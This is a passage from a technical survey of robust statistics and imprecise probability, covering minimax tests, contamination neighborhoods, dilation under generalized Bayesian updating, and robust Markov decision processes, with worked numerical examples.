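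Testing the hypotheses in pairs, with a separate least favorable pair for each test, limits the damage from bad data but gives no minimax guarantee. If the data come from near P₂, neither of the hypotheses that the test between P₀ and P₁ was designed for is true.

Sequential tests recover the minimax guarantee by handling one observation at a time, because least favorable distributions exist for a single observation when the weights on the errors are fixed. The test weights the hypotheses by the likelihood ratios so far, computes the least favorable distributions for the next observation, and stops when the expected reduction in error no longer justifies another observation. Fauß and colleagues report that strictly minimax sequential tests exist for any number of hypotheses, but they require so much computation that they are practical only for small problems.

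In one example, a monitoring system has one normal state and two fault states. The normal state has a known uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The fault distributions are partly unknown and lean towards opposite ends of that interval. At the start, the least favorable distributions for the two faults are mirror images that overlap around zero. Once the data strongly favor the normal state, the least favorable distributions place more probability further from zero. They are then less like each other, but together they resemble the uniform distribution more closely.

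These step-by-step distributions combine into one joint distribution of all the data under each hypothesis, so a Bayesian can still describe the test as a response to a single belief. But that belief would be strange to hold in advance, because under it, the distribution of later observations depends on how close the test is to a decision and on how much the analyst dislikes each error.

### Estimating and testing around the same model

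The worst case also changes when the nominal model stays the same and only the task changes. Let the nominal model be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let ε be 0.05. For estimating the centre, the least favorable distribution has exponential tails on both sides, while in a test against another mean, the worst contaminant imitates the rival. These are the resulting probabilities of a reading far from zero:

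| | Below −1.45 | Above 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Worst case for estimating the centre | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Worst case for a test against mean 1 | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Worst case for a test against mean −1 | 12.0% | 7.0% |

An agent that keeps the whole neighborhood as its belief can carry out each of the three tasks with the best possible guarantee. If it kept only the least favorable distribution for one task, it would have the wrong distribution for the other two.

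### A side bet

Suppose that after the agent finishes the test against mean 1, someone offers it a bet on a further reading. The bet pays 1 if the reading is above 1.45, costs 1 if it is below −1.45, and pays nothing otherwise. An agent that believed the worst case for that test would expect to gain 0.12 − 0.07 = 0.05, so it would pay 0.03 for the bet.

The agent with the set would refuse the bet. Its expected value under the nominal model is 0, because the normal distribution is symmetric, and contamination can move this value anywhere between −0.05 and 0.05. After a payment of 0.03, the lower expectation is −0.08, which is worse than the value of 0 from declining.

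One refusal is still compatible with a single belief, such as belief in the nominal model, but two may not be. Suppose that on separate occasions someone offers the agent 0.03 to take the bet and 0.03 to take the opposite side. Each offer has a lower expectation of 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the agent refuses both. A person with a single belief who expects the bet to yield v refuses the first offer only if v is at most −0.03 and the second only if v is at least 0.03, and no number satisfies both conditions.

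The two bets cancel, however, so accepting both guarantees a gain of 0.06. The agent with the set would accept them as a package, so a defender of single distributions can argue that the refusals depend on how the choices were presented.

*Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (Greinecker and Kuzmics, 2022) develops this argument for financial markets. In its example, an asset will be worth −1 or 1, and a trader may buy or sell at most one unit. If the trader's probabilities for the higher value range from ¼ to ¾, the worst-case rule is to buy at prices below −½, sell at prices above ½ and not trade in between. A trader with a single probability would trade at every price except one.

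Now suppose the trader must choose an order in advance, stating how much to buy or sell at each price, and that the price carries no information about the asset's value. If every price between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the trader can improve on the cautious order by also buying between −½ and 0 and selling between 0 and ½. This adds an expected quarter of a unit bought at an average price of −0.25 and a quarter of a unit sold at an average price of 0.25. The expected purchases and sales cancel, leaving an expected gain of 0.125 whatever the asset is worth. The cautious order is therefore not optimal even under the worst-case rule.

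Greinecker and Kuzmics prove that this holds generally in their model, even when the trader is also unsure how prices relate to values. If no expected-utility maximizer with the same attitude to risk would choose an order, some other order does better in every state. For a trader with a set of beliefs, a single belief that explains the order can always be found in the closed convex hull of that set, so it need not be extreme.

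### Wald's complete-class theorem

A theorem that Wald published in 1947 underlies these results. It implies, roughly, that an analyst who wants to avoid inferior procedures need only consider those that minimize expected loss under some prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to the possible distributions. A class of procedures is complete if, for every procedure outside it, the class contains one that is never worse and sometimes better. Wald and Wolfowitz (1951), in *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions*, studied the smallest such class when there are finitely many distributions and decisions.

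With m possible distributions, each procedure has m expected losses, which define a point in m-dimensional space. If the analyst may choose among procedures at random, the achievable points form a convex set. If no other procedure has a smaller expected loss than a given procedure under every distribution, a plane can separate this set from the points that are lower than the given procedure's point in every coordinate. None of the plane's coefficients is negative. Scaled to add up to 1, they form a prior under which the given procedure has the smallest expected loss.

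Greinecker and Kuzmics illustrate what the theorem rules out with a variant of Ellsberg's two urns, in which the known urn holds 49 white and 51 black balls. Some people would still rather bet on white from this urn than on either colour from the unknown urn. No single belief can justify this preference. Howard Raiffa pointed out in 1961 that tossing a coin to choose which colour to bet on from the unknown urn gives a 50% chance of winning, compared with 49% for white from the known urn.

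Kuzmics (2017) concludes in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty* that a person who follows Wald's approach always chooses as if maximizing expected utility, even if their preferences violate expected utility theory. This includes a person who uses the minimax rule.

### One prior over a richer model

The defender can now answer the examples in which the worst case changed from task to task by saying that the agent should choose one plan for the estimate, the tests and the bets together. If this combined problem has a saddle point, the whole plan is optimal against a single least favorable distribution.

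If the agent decides on each offer as it comes, the defender can enlarge the model so that the offer itself carries information. A person who refuses both of the 0.03 offers may believe that whoever makes an offer knows which side will lose. This person expects the bet to lose at least 0.03 on hearing the first offer, and expects the same of the opposite side on hearing the second. One prior over offers and readings then explains both refusals. *On the Rejectability of the Subjective Expected Utility Theory* argues more generally that choices can refute expected utility theory only relative to an assumed list of possible states, and that a different list may restore it. Leonard Savage had already admitted that he knew no general criteria for choosing this list.

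The reply succeeds as a description of behavior. But if a lottery decides which offer the agent receives, nobody has a reason to think the offer is informative, so the defender must credit the agent with a belief that the agent has no evidence for and may sincerely reject. A prior that the defender can adjust after seeing the choices also predicts very little.

To find the least favorable distribution, the prior that matches a minimax plan, one has to know the set, the available acts and the losses. If the loss from a false alarm increases, this prior may change even though the agent has learned nothing new about the world. In ordinary Bayesian theory, beliefs and desires are separate, so a person does not revise the probability of rain because the picnic has become more important. The set has this independence from desires, which the least favorable distribution lacks. The set therefore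 helps explain which distribution the agent will act on when the stakes or the options change.

An agent could avoid having to keep changing the distribution by planning everything at once, but only if it could list all its future decisions and their losses in advance. A statistician with one test to run can do this. An agent that does not know what choices it will face can keep the set and later use it to compute the relevant worst case.

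An agent that follows Bewley's theory also leaves some options unranked. The expected value of the bet on the further reading ranges from −0.05 to 0.05, so this agent has no preference between taking and declining it, even with an added payment of 0.01. With a single probability, a small payment always breaks a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this difference to answer the claim that behavior can never distinguish indecision from indifference.

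Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, found experimental evidence that people sometimes cannot rank their options. Choices that conflicted with expected utility often also conflicted with flexible models in which people can rank all their options. This counts against the minimax rule as a description of people, since that rule ranks every option, but it doesn't support the claim that a single probability describes them.

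### What follows for sharp credences

For a fixed decision problem with a saddle point, the minimax procedure is optimal under some sharp distribution, which gives each event a single exact probability. For tests between two hypotheses bounded by two-alternating capacities, the minimax procedure is optimal under the same pair of distributions, one for each hypothesis, at every threshold and sample size. This also holds for any other decision whose loss depends only on which hypothesis is true. The pair depends on both hypotheses, so testing the same nominal model against a new alternative generally requires a new pair.

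For separate bets, a sharp distribution can reproduce all the agent's choices only if the set contains a single distribution. Suppose two members of the set disagree about an event, so its lower probability l is smaller than its upper probability u. Let b and s be prices with l < b < s < u, and consider a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The agent refuses to buy the ticket at b because the ticket's lower expectation, l, is less than b. It also refuses to sell at s because the ticket's upper expectation, u, is more than s. A person with a sharp probability p refuses both offers only if p ≤ b and p ≥ s, which is impossible because b < s. The proof assumes that the agent judges each offer by itself and does not model the offer as evidence. The defender's reply gives up both assumptions.

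The complete-class theorem does not require the prior to be reasonable. Even a person who is certain of an absurd hypothesis chooses procedures that are optimal under some prior. The theorem gives an agent a reason to avoid plans that another plan beats under every distribution, and an agent with a set of distributions can avoid them by planning ahead. The theorem does not show that the agent's evidence supports one distribution in the set over the others.

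## What happens to a contamination set when evidence comes in

An agent that represents its beliefs by a set of distributions has to revise the set when it learns something. The standard method, which Walley named the generalized Bayes rule, applies Bayes' rule to each distribution and keeps all the results. For a contamination set, the outcome depends on whether the contamination applies to the prior, the entire model or each observation.

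### Contaminating the prior

Huber contaminated the distribution of the observations, but robust Bayesian statisticians often contaminate the prior for an unknown quantity θ. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the priors

π = (1−ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the prior that the analyst has elicited, q is the contamination, and ε is the amount of error in π₀ that the analyst considers possible. In one version q can be any distribution. In another it must be symmetric with a single peak.

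Let L(θ) be the likelihood of the data and m₀ its average under π₀. If q is unrestricted, the posterior probability of a set A of values is highest when q puts all its weight on the most likely value inside A, and lowest when q puts it on the most likely value outside. With L_A and L_Aᶜ for these two maximum likelihoods, the range runs from

(1−ε)m₀π₀(A|x) / [(1−ε)m₀ + εL_Aᶜ]

to

[(1−ε)m₀π₀(A|x) + εL_A] / [(1−ε)m₀ + εL_A].

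Suppose that π₀ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the instrument's errors also have standard deviation 1, and ε is 0.1. After one reading, the analyst computes the usual 95% credible interval, which has a posterior probability of 95% under π₀:

| Reading | 95% interval under π₀ | Range of its posterior probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.89 to 1.89 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.61 to 3.39 | 0.10 to 0.99 |

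A reading of 4 is improbable under π₀, so a contaminant concentrated near 4 explains it much better and dominates the posterior.

Berger and Berliner gave more attention to a second use of the set, using the data to select one prior from it. The type-II maximum likelihood prior is the member that gives the observed data the highest probability. If q is unrestricted, the selected q puts all its weight on the reading. The posterior mean is then 0.58 for a reading of 1, close to the 0.5 that π₀ gives, but 3.79 for a reading of 4, where π₀ gives 2. The estimate stays close to the one from the elicited prior when the data agree with that prior, and moves close to the reading when they conflict.

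A contaminant q that put all its probability on the observed value before the reading was taken is implausible, which is a reason to restrict q. If q must be symmetric around 0 with a single peak, the selected q for a reading of 4 is uniform between about −5.3 and 5.3, and the posterior mean is 3.2.

### A bound for other sets of priors

Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, found a bound that applies to any set of priors. Let U be the Choquet integral of the likelihood over A, computed from the upper probabilities, and let V be the corresponding integral over Aᶜ, computed from the lower probabilities. The posterior probability of A is then at most

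U/(U + V).

Wasserman and Kadane proved that, for compact sets closed under majorization, the bound is exact if and only if the upper prior probability is two-alternating. Closed under majorization roughly means that if a set contains a distribution, it also contains every more even one. The bound is exact when a single prior makes the first integral as large as possible and the second as small as possible. The first integral depends on events inside A, the second depends on events that contain A, and all these events together are nested. Two-alternation therefore guarantees a prior that is extreme for all of them, as it did for rejection regions in the Huber–Strassen theorem. For contaminated priors, U is (1−ε)m₀π₀(A|x) + εL_A and V is (1−ε)m₀π₀(Aᶜ|x), which gives the upper limit above.

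*A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (Caprio, Sale and colleagues, 2023) allows the likelihood to be uncertain too. Its upper bound on the posterior probability of A uses the highest likelihood at each value in A and the lowest at each value outside. The paper also proves that updating preserves two-alternation, so the analyst can use the new upper probability as the next prior. Updating in steps can give wider bounds than updating once on all the data, because the upper probabilities do not fully determine the set of posteriors.

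### Credible intervals in large samples

More data do not necessarily narrow these ranges. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe a result of Pericchi and Walley on the standard interval for a normal mean, which extends 1.96/√n on either side of the sample mean. Under a contaminated prior, the upper and lower posterior probabilities of this interval move apart as n grows. For the same π₀, ε = 0.1 and a sample mean of 0, they are:

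| Observations | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

As n grows, the values that fit the data lie in a narrower range around the sample mean, and π₀ gives that range less probability. Its average likelihood m₀ therefore falls in proportion to 1/√n. A contaminant just outside the interval has about 15% of the maximum likelihood at every n, so it eventually outweighs π₀.

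The agent still learns where θ is. For any fixed interval around the true value, the lower probability approaches 1, because the likelihood of every value outside falls exponentially. To keep a lower probability of 95%, the agent has to report an interval with half-width 3.3/√n at 10,000 observations and 3.9/√n at a million. The interval still shrinks as n grows, though a little more slowly than the standard one.

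### Conditioning the entire model

Updating does more damage if ε is the agent's doubt about its entire model. Suppose the agent learns that an event B has occurred. For a member Q = (1−ε)P + εH,

Q(A|B) = [(1−ε)P(A∩B) + εH(A∩B)] / [(1−ε)P(B) + εH(B)].

This is a weighted average of P(A|B) and H(A|B). The weight on H(A|B) is largest when H made B certain, and it is then

ε′ = ε/((1−ε)P(B) + ε).

Since H can be any distribution on the outcomes in B, the updated set is again a contamination neighborhood, with P(·|B) as its nominal model and ε′ as its contamination level. Members that put less weight on H are also in this set, because the neighborhood grows with the contamination level. If P(B) is below 1, ε′ is larger than ε. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey, 2009) derives this formula for a wider class of capacities that can also give extra weight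 to the best outcome.

The growth is easier to follow in odds. The odds of contamination, ε/(1−ε), are divided by P(B). Let P describe a fair coin with independent tosses, and let ε be 0.01. Every toss doubles the odds of contamination, whichever way it lands:

| Tosses seen | Contamination level | Probability of heads on the next toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.495 to 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.490 to 0.510 |
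| 5 | 0.24 | 0.378 to 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.044 to 0.956 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.000 to 1.000 |

After ten ordinary tosses, the agent is almost completely ignorant about the eleventh, because for each of the 1,024 possible sequences the set contains a member whose contaminant predicted exactly that sequence. The agent never has to commit to one alternative to the fair coin in advance, whereas a Bayesian who did so would usually find that the alternative had predicted the data no better than the coin.

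### Conditioning when each observation may be bad

If each toss separately has a 1% chance of contamination, the probability of heads on the next toss stays between 0.495 and 0.505 however the earlier tosses landed. The level ε is fixed for each toss, but the agent can still accumulate evidence about other questions.

Suppose the agent wants to know whether a coin lands heads 80% or 50% of the time, and every toss lands heads. The table gives the smallest likelihood ratio in favor of the 80% coin that a contaminant can produce, with ε = 0.01 under both hypotheses:

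| Heads in a row | No contamination | Each toss contaminated | Entire sequence contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 90 | 9.7 |
| 20 | 12,000 | 8,100 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 1,300,000 | 730,000 | 0.12 |

Contaminating each toss lowers the ratio for one head from 1.6 to 0.792/0.505, or about 1.57. Contaminating the entire sequence instead gives the 50% hypothesis a 1% chance of a contaminant that always produces heads. The probability of 30 heads in a row under the clean 80% model is only about 0.1%, so the contaminant explains such a run better. After a long enough run of heads, the evidence no longer reliably favors the 80% coin.

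### Dilation

In the coin example, the interval for the next toss widens whether the first toss lands heads or tails. This is called dilation, which occurs when the new interval contains the old one and extends beyond it for every possible outcome of an observation.

A set can dilate even when it gives an event an exact probability. In the two-coin set, where both coins are fair but their dependence is unknown, every member gives heads on the second coin a probability of ½. If p is the probability of two heads, the probability of heads on the second coin is 2p after the first lands heads and 1−2p after it lands tails. Since p can be anything from 0 to ½, the agent's probability for heads on the second coin widens from exactly ½ to [0, 1] whichever way the first coin falls.

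Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, give a clinical example with the same structure. A fair draw assigns treatment I to one of two patients, Oreta and Tang, and treatment II to the other. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more is ½. Once the agent knows who received which treatment, the symmetry no longer holds. If the agent knows nothing about the treatments or the patients, the probability can then be anything from 0 to 1.

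The opposite of dilation cannot happen under the generalized Bayes rule. No observation can narrow an event's probability interval, from either end, for every possible outcome. Some member of the set gives the event its lower probability l. For that member, l is the average of the event's probabilities after the various outcomes, so at least one of these is no higher than l. The same argument applies to the upper probability. In a contamination set, even a single outcome never narrows an interval unless it settles whether the event happened, since the width otherwise rises from ε to ε′.

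A wider interval can still move away from the old one, in which case there is no dilation. The lower probability of A falls after B if (1−ε′)P(A|B) < (1−ε)P(A). Substituting ε′ and treating the upper probability in the same way gives the exact condition, which must hold for every outcome B:

−εP(Aᶜ)P(Bᶜ) < P(A∩B) − P(A)P(B) < εP(A)P(Bᶜ).

The middle term is zero when A and B are independent under P, so an observation that is irrelevant under the nominal model always causes dilation, however small ε is.

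If the nominal probabilities are P(A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.5, and ε = 0.1, the initial interval for A is [0.27, 0.37]. The agent then learns whether B occurred. If this is weak evidence about A and moves its nominal probability to 0.32 or 0.28, the new interval is [0.26, 0.44] or [0.23, 0.41], and both contain the old one. If it is strong evidence and moves the nominal probability to 0.5 or 0.1, the new interval is [0.41, 0.59] or [0.08, 0.26]. These intervals are just as wide as in the weak case, but they lie entirely above or below the old one, so the agent has learned whether A is more or less probable than before.

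Informative data can also prevent dilation in other sets. Wasserman and Seidenfeld consider a coin whose unknown chance of heads lies in one of k equal intervals. The prior gives each interval a probability of 1/k but does not specify how that probability is spread within the interval. With ten intervals and one toss, only the two middle intervals, from 0.4 to 0.6, dilate. As k grows, the share of values in dilating intervals shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

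Dilation concerns uncertainty about one event, but an agent may care more about its overall uncertainty. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen say that a set distends when every possible outcome would increase the largest disagreement between any two members about any event. They show that dilation and distention can each occur without the other. The largest disagreement in a contamination set is ε, so every observation distends the set if P gives each outcome a probability below 1 and each outcome leaves at least two possibilities open.

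Stewart and Nielsen also point out that dilation in the short run is compatible with agreement in the long run. Under suitable assumptions, distributions that initially differ converge as evidence accumulates. One assumption is that they assign probability zero to the same events, but members of a contamination neighborhood generally do not.

### Why density-ratio neighborhoods do not dilate

A density-ratio neighborhood contains every distribution whose density, divided by the nominal density, varies by at most a factor k between any two outcomes. Conditioning on an event B discards the outcomes outside B and rescales the densities on the rest, which cannot increase this factor. The set therefore keeps the same k after every observation.

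In such a set, the odds of an event range from 1/k times to k times its nominal odds. Both limits rise and fall with the nominal probability, so no outcome can lower the lower limit while raising the upper one, and there is no dilation. With k = 1.02, the probability of heads for a fair coin ranges from 0.495 to 0.505, as it did with ε = 0.01, but here the range stays the same after ten tosses or a thousand.

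Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that among neighborhoods of the uniform distribution that treat all outcomes alike, density-ratio neighborhoods are the only ones that never dilate. A smaller contamination set still dilates, so dilation here depends on the set's shape rather than its size.

However, a density-ratio set with a small k does not protect against the arbitrary gross errors that Huber introduced contamination to handle. An event with probability one in a thousand under P has probability at most about k in a thousand under any distribution in the set, and an event that is impossible under P stays impossible.

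### Does dilation count against sets of probabilities?

Pedersen and Wheeler write in *Demystifying Dilation* that some critics think dilation refutes imprecise probability. These critics hold that new information should reduce ignorance, or leave it unchanged if irrelevant. Roger White, for example, prefers the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish, so the agent has a single distribution and never dilates.

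Stewart and Nielsen discuss an example in which the set has two members, one giving an event G a probability of 0.1 and the other 0.9. Under both, a coin is fair and independent of G. A match occurs if G happens and the coin lands heads, or if G does not happen and the coin lands tails. Before the toss, the probability of a match is exactly ½ under both members. After heads, a match means that G happened, so its probability is 0.1 under the first member and 0.9 under the second. After tails, a match means that G did not happen, so the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. It seems strange that learning the result of a fair coin toss, unrelated to G, should replace an exact probability with two very different ones.

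Defenders reply that the uncertainty was there from the start. In a published discussion of Wasserman and Seidenfeld's paper, the statistician Constantinos Goutis argued that the exact ½ hides ignorance about how the event and the observation are related. Wasserman and Seidenfeld agreed, and described dilation as a way to detect indeterminacy hidden in the initial set. In the example, the agent never knew the probability of getting both a match and heads, only that the errors cancelled when it averaged over heads and tails.

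Pedersen and Wheeler add that learning one event can dilate the other only if the two are dependent under at least one member of the set. In their view, the most sensational examples of dilation rest on confusing the coin's independence of G with its independence of a match. They also warn that an observation may leave an interval unchanged even though the events are dependent under some members. Nielsen and Stewart (2021) later gave counterexamples to Pedersen and Wheeler's general characterization of dilation, but these do not affect the condition for contamination sets above.

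The defenders' reply is convincing for the two coins, because someone who knows nothing about how the coins are connected has no good estimate for the second after seeing the first. It also explains the ten tosses, because the agent was already very uncertain in relative terms before them. The probability of any given sequence followed by heads ranged from 0.00048 to 0.0105, a factor of about 22. But few people who suspect a 1% flaw in their model of a coin would endorse that range. For them, the result is a reason to reject the contamination set as a description of their belief, but not to reject all sets of probabilities.

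Wasserman and Seidenfeld distinguish two attitudes toward the set. An analyst may use a set because there was no time to specify a prior fully, in which case further work could narrow it and make dilation fade. Alternatively, as Levi and Walley allow, the set may be a complete account of an indeterminate belief. Dilation is then permanent because there is nothing to sharpen. Wasserman found the consequences unacceptable. For example, an agent may accept a bet now that it would refuse after every possible outcome of an observation.

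Dilation would be hard to avoid altogether. Wasserman and Seidenfeld report that whenever a set gives some event an inexact probability, adding suitable independent coin tosses creates an event that dilates. This applies even to density-ratio neighborhoods, because requiring exact independence from the coins changes the shape of the enlarged set.

### Other ways to update

Another response is to blame the generalized Bayes rule, which never discards a member for giving the evidence a low probability. Dempster's rule, from Arthur Dempster's work on upper and lower probabilities, keeps only the members that gave the observed event the highest probability, then conditions them on that event. The geometric rule does the same with the members that gave it the lowest probability. Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, point out that Dempster's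 rule corresponds to the type-II maximum likelihood choice of a prior.

The three prisoners problem, one of Gong and Meng's examples, separates the rules. One of three prisoners, chosen at random, will receive parole and the other two will be executed. The first prisoner asks the guard to name one of the other two who will die. If the first prisoner is the lucky one, the guard can name either, and nobody knows how the guard would choose. Let x be the probability of naming the second prisoner in that case. If the guard names the second, the first prisoner's chance of survival is x/(1+x). The rules give:

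| Rule | Chance of survival before | Chance after either answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized Bayes rule | ⅓ | 0 to ½ |
| Dempster's rule | ⅓ | ½ |
| Geometric rule | ⅓ | 0 |

The generalized Bayes rule dilates the interval. The other two rules give exact answers, but they make the agent exploitable. An agent that follows Dempster's rule would sell for 0.34 today a ticket that pays 1 if the first prisoner survives, then buy it back for 0.49 after the guard answers, whatever the answer is. It is certain to lose 0.15, which Gong and Meng call sure loss. The generalized Bayes rule avoids sure loss for the same reason that it cannot narrow an interval under every possible outcome.

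Dempster's rule does not slow the growth of ε in a contamination set, because it keeps the members whose contaminant gave B probability 1, and these already produce the largest ε′. The geometric rule keeps the members whose contaminant gave B probability 0. Eichberger and colleagues' formulas imply that ε then drops to zero, so a single coin toss would remove all the agent's doubt about its model.

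Augustin and Schollmeyer favor a compromise that Cattaneo introduced, which discards only the members that gave the observed event less than α times the highest probability any member gave it. With α = 0 this is the generalized Bayes rule, and with α = 1 it is Dempster's rule. Unlike the generalized Bayes rule, it lets an agent that begins with every possible distribution learn, provided α is positive. But for a contamination set, α = 0 and α = 1 give the same intervals, so every α in between does too. None of these rules helps with the two coins either, because every member gives the first coin the same probability of heads, so the rules discard none of them.

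Other proposals restrict which evidence the agent uses. Henry Kyburg's theory of evidential probability selects the most precise estimate available, which prevents dilation but conflicts with Bayesian conditioning. Pedersen and Wheeler also describe a proposal by Peter Grünwald and Joseph Halpern in which the agent first decides whether a given piece of evidence is worth updating on.

### Free information and abandoned plans

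The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximizing expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free information before deciding. At worst, the information does not change its choice. Because of dilation, this result does not hold for an agent that judges acts by their lower expectations.

Suppose the agent can buy, for 0.4, a ticket that pays 1 if the second of the two coins lands heads. Without further information, the ticket's expected gain is 0.1 under every member of the set. If the agent sees the first coin before deciding, the lower expectation falls to −0.4 and the agent declines. An agent that foresees this would pay almost 0.1 not to see the first coin. Stewart and Nielsen cite Kadane and colleagues, who called such payments "negative tuition". For an expert system in which dilation occurred, Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann suggested not gathering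 the information.

The information does no harm by itself, because the agent could look at the first coin and still buy the ticket. Judged in advance, that plan also has an expected gain of 0.1 under every member of the set. The problem is that the agent no longer wants to buy the ticket after seeing the coin.

Contamination sets lead to the same conflict. In the fair coin example, with ε = 0.01 for the entire sequence, suppose the ticket pays 1 if the eleventh toss lands heads. The plan to watch ten tosses and then buy at 0.4 has a lower expectation of 0.495 − 0.4 = 0.095. After the ten tosses, the lower expectation of buying is 0.044 − 0.4 = −0.356, so the agent abandons the plan whatever the outcomes were.

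Updating can also change the result of a test. Contaminating the entire data set does not change the minimax test when both errors are equally bad. So an agent deciding between the 80% and 50% coins, with a prior of ½ for each, would plan to choose the 80% coin if it saw 30 heads. But if it sees the 30 heads and updates every member of the set, the probability of the 80% coin ranges from 0.11 to almost 1. Because this range includes ½, the minimax choice is now to guess by tossing a fair coin.

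For an agent with a single distribution, choosing a complete plan in advance and choosing step by step lead to the same acts. Pedersen and Wheeler note that this equivalence fails for sets of probabilities, and that some alleged refutations of imprecise decision theory wrongly assume it.

An agent can respond by predicting its later choices and planning around them, which leads it to pay to remain ignorant. It can also bind itself to the original plan. Free information is then harmless, but the agent must perform acts that it ranks below the alternatives after updating. The conflict over the eleventh toss does not arise if the agent contaminates each toss separately. The ticket's lower expectation is then 0.095 both before and after the first ten tosses, so the agent has no reason to change its plan.

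## Planning a sequence of actions against contaminated dynamics

An agent's actions often change the situations it faces later, so it needs a plan for a whole sequence of decisions. If the agent already knows the set of possible models and experience does not change this set, it only has to plan. The result depends heavily on whether the agent is uncertain about each step separately or about its entire model at once.

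### Markov decision processes and their robust form

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, an agent in state s chooses an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a new state with probabilities P that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a stationary policy looks only at the current state. The goal is to maximize the expected total reward, where a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as a reward now. The discount factor γ is below 1, and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. For γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps.

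Let V(s) be the largest expected total that the agent can obtain from state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γE_P V],

where E_P V is the expected value of the next state. Dynamic programming solves this equation by starting from any guess for V and applying the right-hand side again and again. Each round shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ.

The transition probabilities usually come from data, and errors in them can make the resulting policy perform badly. In the early 2000s, Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, therefore gave each state and action a set of distributions for the next state. The agent judges a policy by its lowest expected total reward over these sets. The robust Bellman equation is

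V(s) = max over a of min over p of [r(s,a) + γE_p V],

where p ranges over the set for s and a.

### Rectangularity

This equation uses the worst distribution for each state and action separately. That is correct if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that an opponent's choice at one step does not restrict its choices at any other. Iyengar took the condition from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider.

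The opponent tries to make the agent do as badly as possible from every state that might come next. If the set is rectangular, the opponent can choose the worst continuation for each of these states at once, whatever it chose for the current step. The agent can therefore work out the worst continuations first, and then find the worst distribution over the next state.

Suppose instead that the agent is equally likely to reach either of two states. The expected reward is p in the first and 1−p in the second, where p is the same unknown number between 0 and 1 in both. The agent's overall expected reward is then ½ for every p. The robust Bellman equation is too pessimistic and gives 0, because it takes the worst case in each state separately, using p = 0 in the first and p = 1 in the second.

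A rectangular set also gives the agent no reason to abandon its plan, whereas updating a contamination set sometimes did. When the agent reaches a later state, it faces the same equation it solved for that state in advance.

### Contamination of every transition

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves its policy using the rewards it receives. Researchers in this field have applied Huber's neighborhood to transitions, usually writing R for the contamination level of a single transition. For each state and action, the next state is drawn from (1−R)P + Rq, where P is the nominal transition distribution and q can be any distribution over the states. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites Huber's 1965 paper on tests as an earlier use of the same set.

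The lower-expectation formula for contamination then gives

V(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ(1−R)E_P V + γR·min V],

where min V is the value of the worst state. If R is the same everywhere, the last term is the same for every state and action, so it cannot affect which action is best. Wang, Ho and Petrik (2022), in *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, conclude that the robust policy is simply the ordinary optimal policy for the smaller discount factor γ(1−R).

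To check this, let W be the ordinary optimal value under the nominal model with that smaller discount factor, so that

W(s) = max over a of [r(s,a) + γ(1−R)E_P W].

Now try V(s) = W(s) + c. The same action is best in both equations, and the constants match if

c = γ(1−R)c + γR(min W + c), which gives c = γR·min W/(1−γ).

The robust equation has only one solution, so this is it. For γ = 0.99 and R = 0.05, the smaller discount factor is 0.9405, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 17.

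This result is consistent with the earlier rule that contamination does not change the ranking of acts with the same worst payoff, and the rule explains it. All actions have the same worst next state, so R does not change how the agent ranks distributions over next states. But the immediate reward is certain, while the agent can count on a reward k steps ahead only if none of the k transitions is contaminated, so the later reward's weight is multiplied by (1−R)ᵏ. In a game with a fixed number of moves and a payoff only at the end, this factor is the same for all payoffs, so contamination does not change the best policy.

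As in Huber's estimation problem, the set has a least favorable member. It follows the nominal model, except that at each step it sends the agent to the worst state with probability R. The robust policy is optimal for this environment.

*Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) assumes a fail state with a value of 0, the minimum over all states. The constant c is then 0, and contamination works like a probability R of dying at each step, which shortens the horizon. The paper also considers constraints, such as a minimum level for a second kind of reward. It recommends keeping the original discount factor when setting the constraint thresholds and testing the policy, because the shorter horizon is only a consequence of seeking robustness.

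### Dangers that depend on the action

Wang and colleagues think this equivalence shows how limited the contamination set is. A designer could get the same policy by changing one number in an ordinary planner, which makes the agent less patient but does not teach it to avoid particular dangers.

Suppose that an agent walks to a goal worth 100, with γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01. One route takes 10 steps along the edge of a cliff, and the other takes 14 steps well inland. An agent that falls gets nothing. The routes have these values:

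| | Along the edge | Inland |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 90.4 | 86.9 |
| Contamination can move the agent anywhere | 81.8 | 75.5 |
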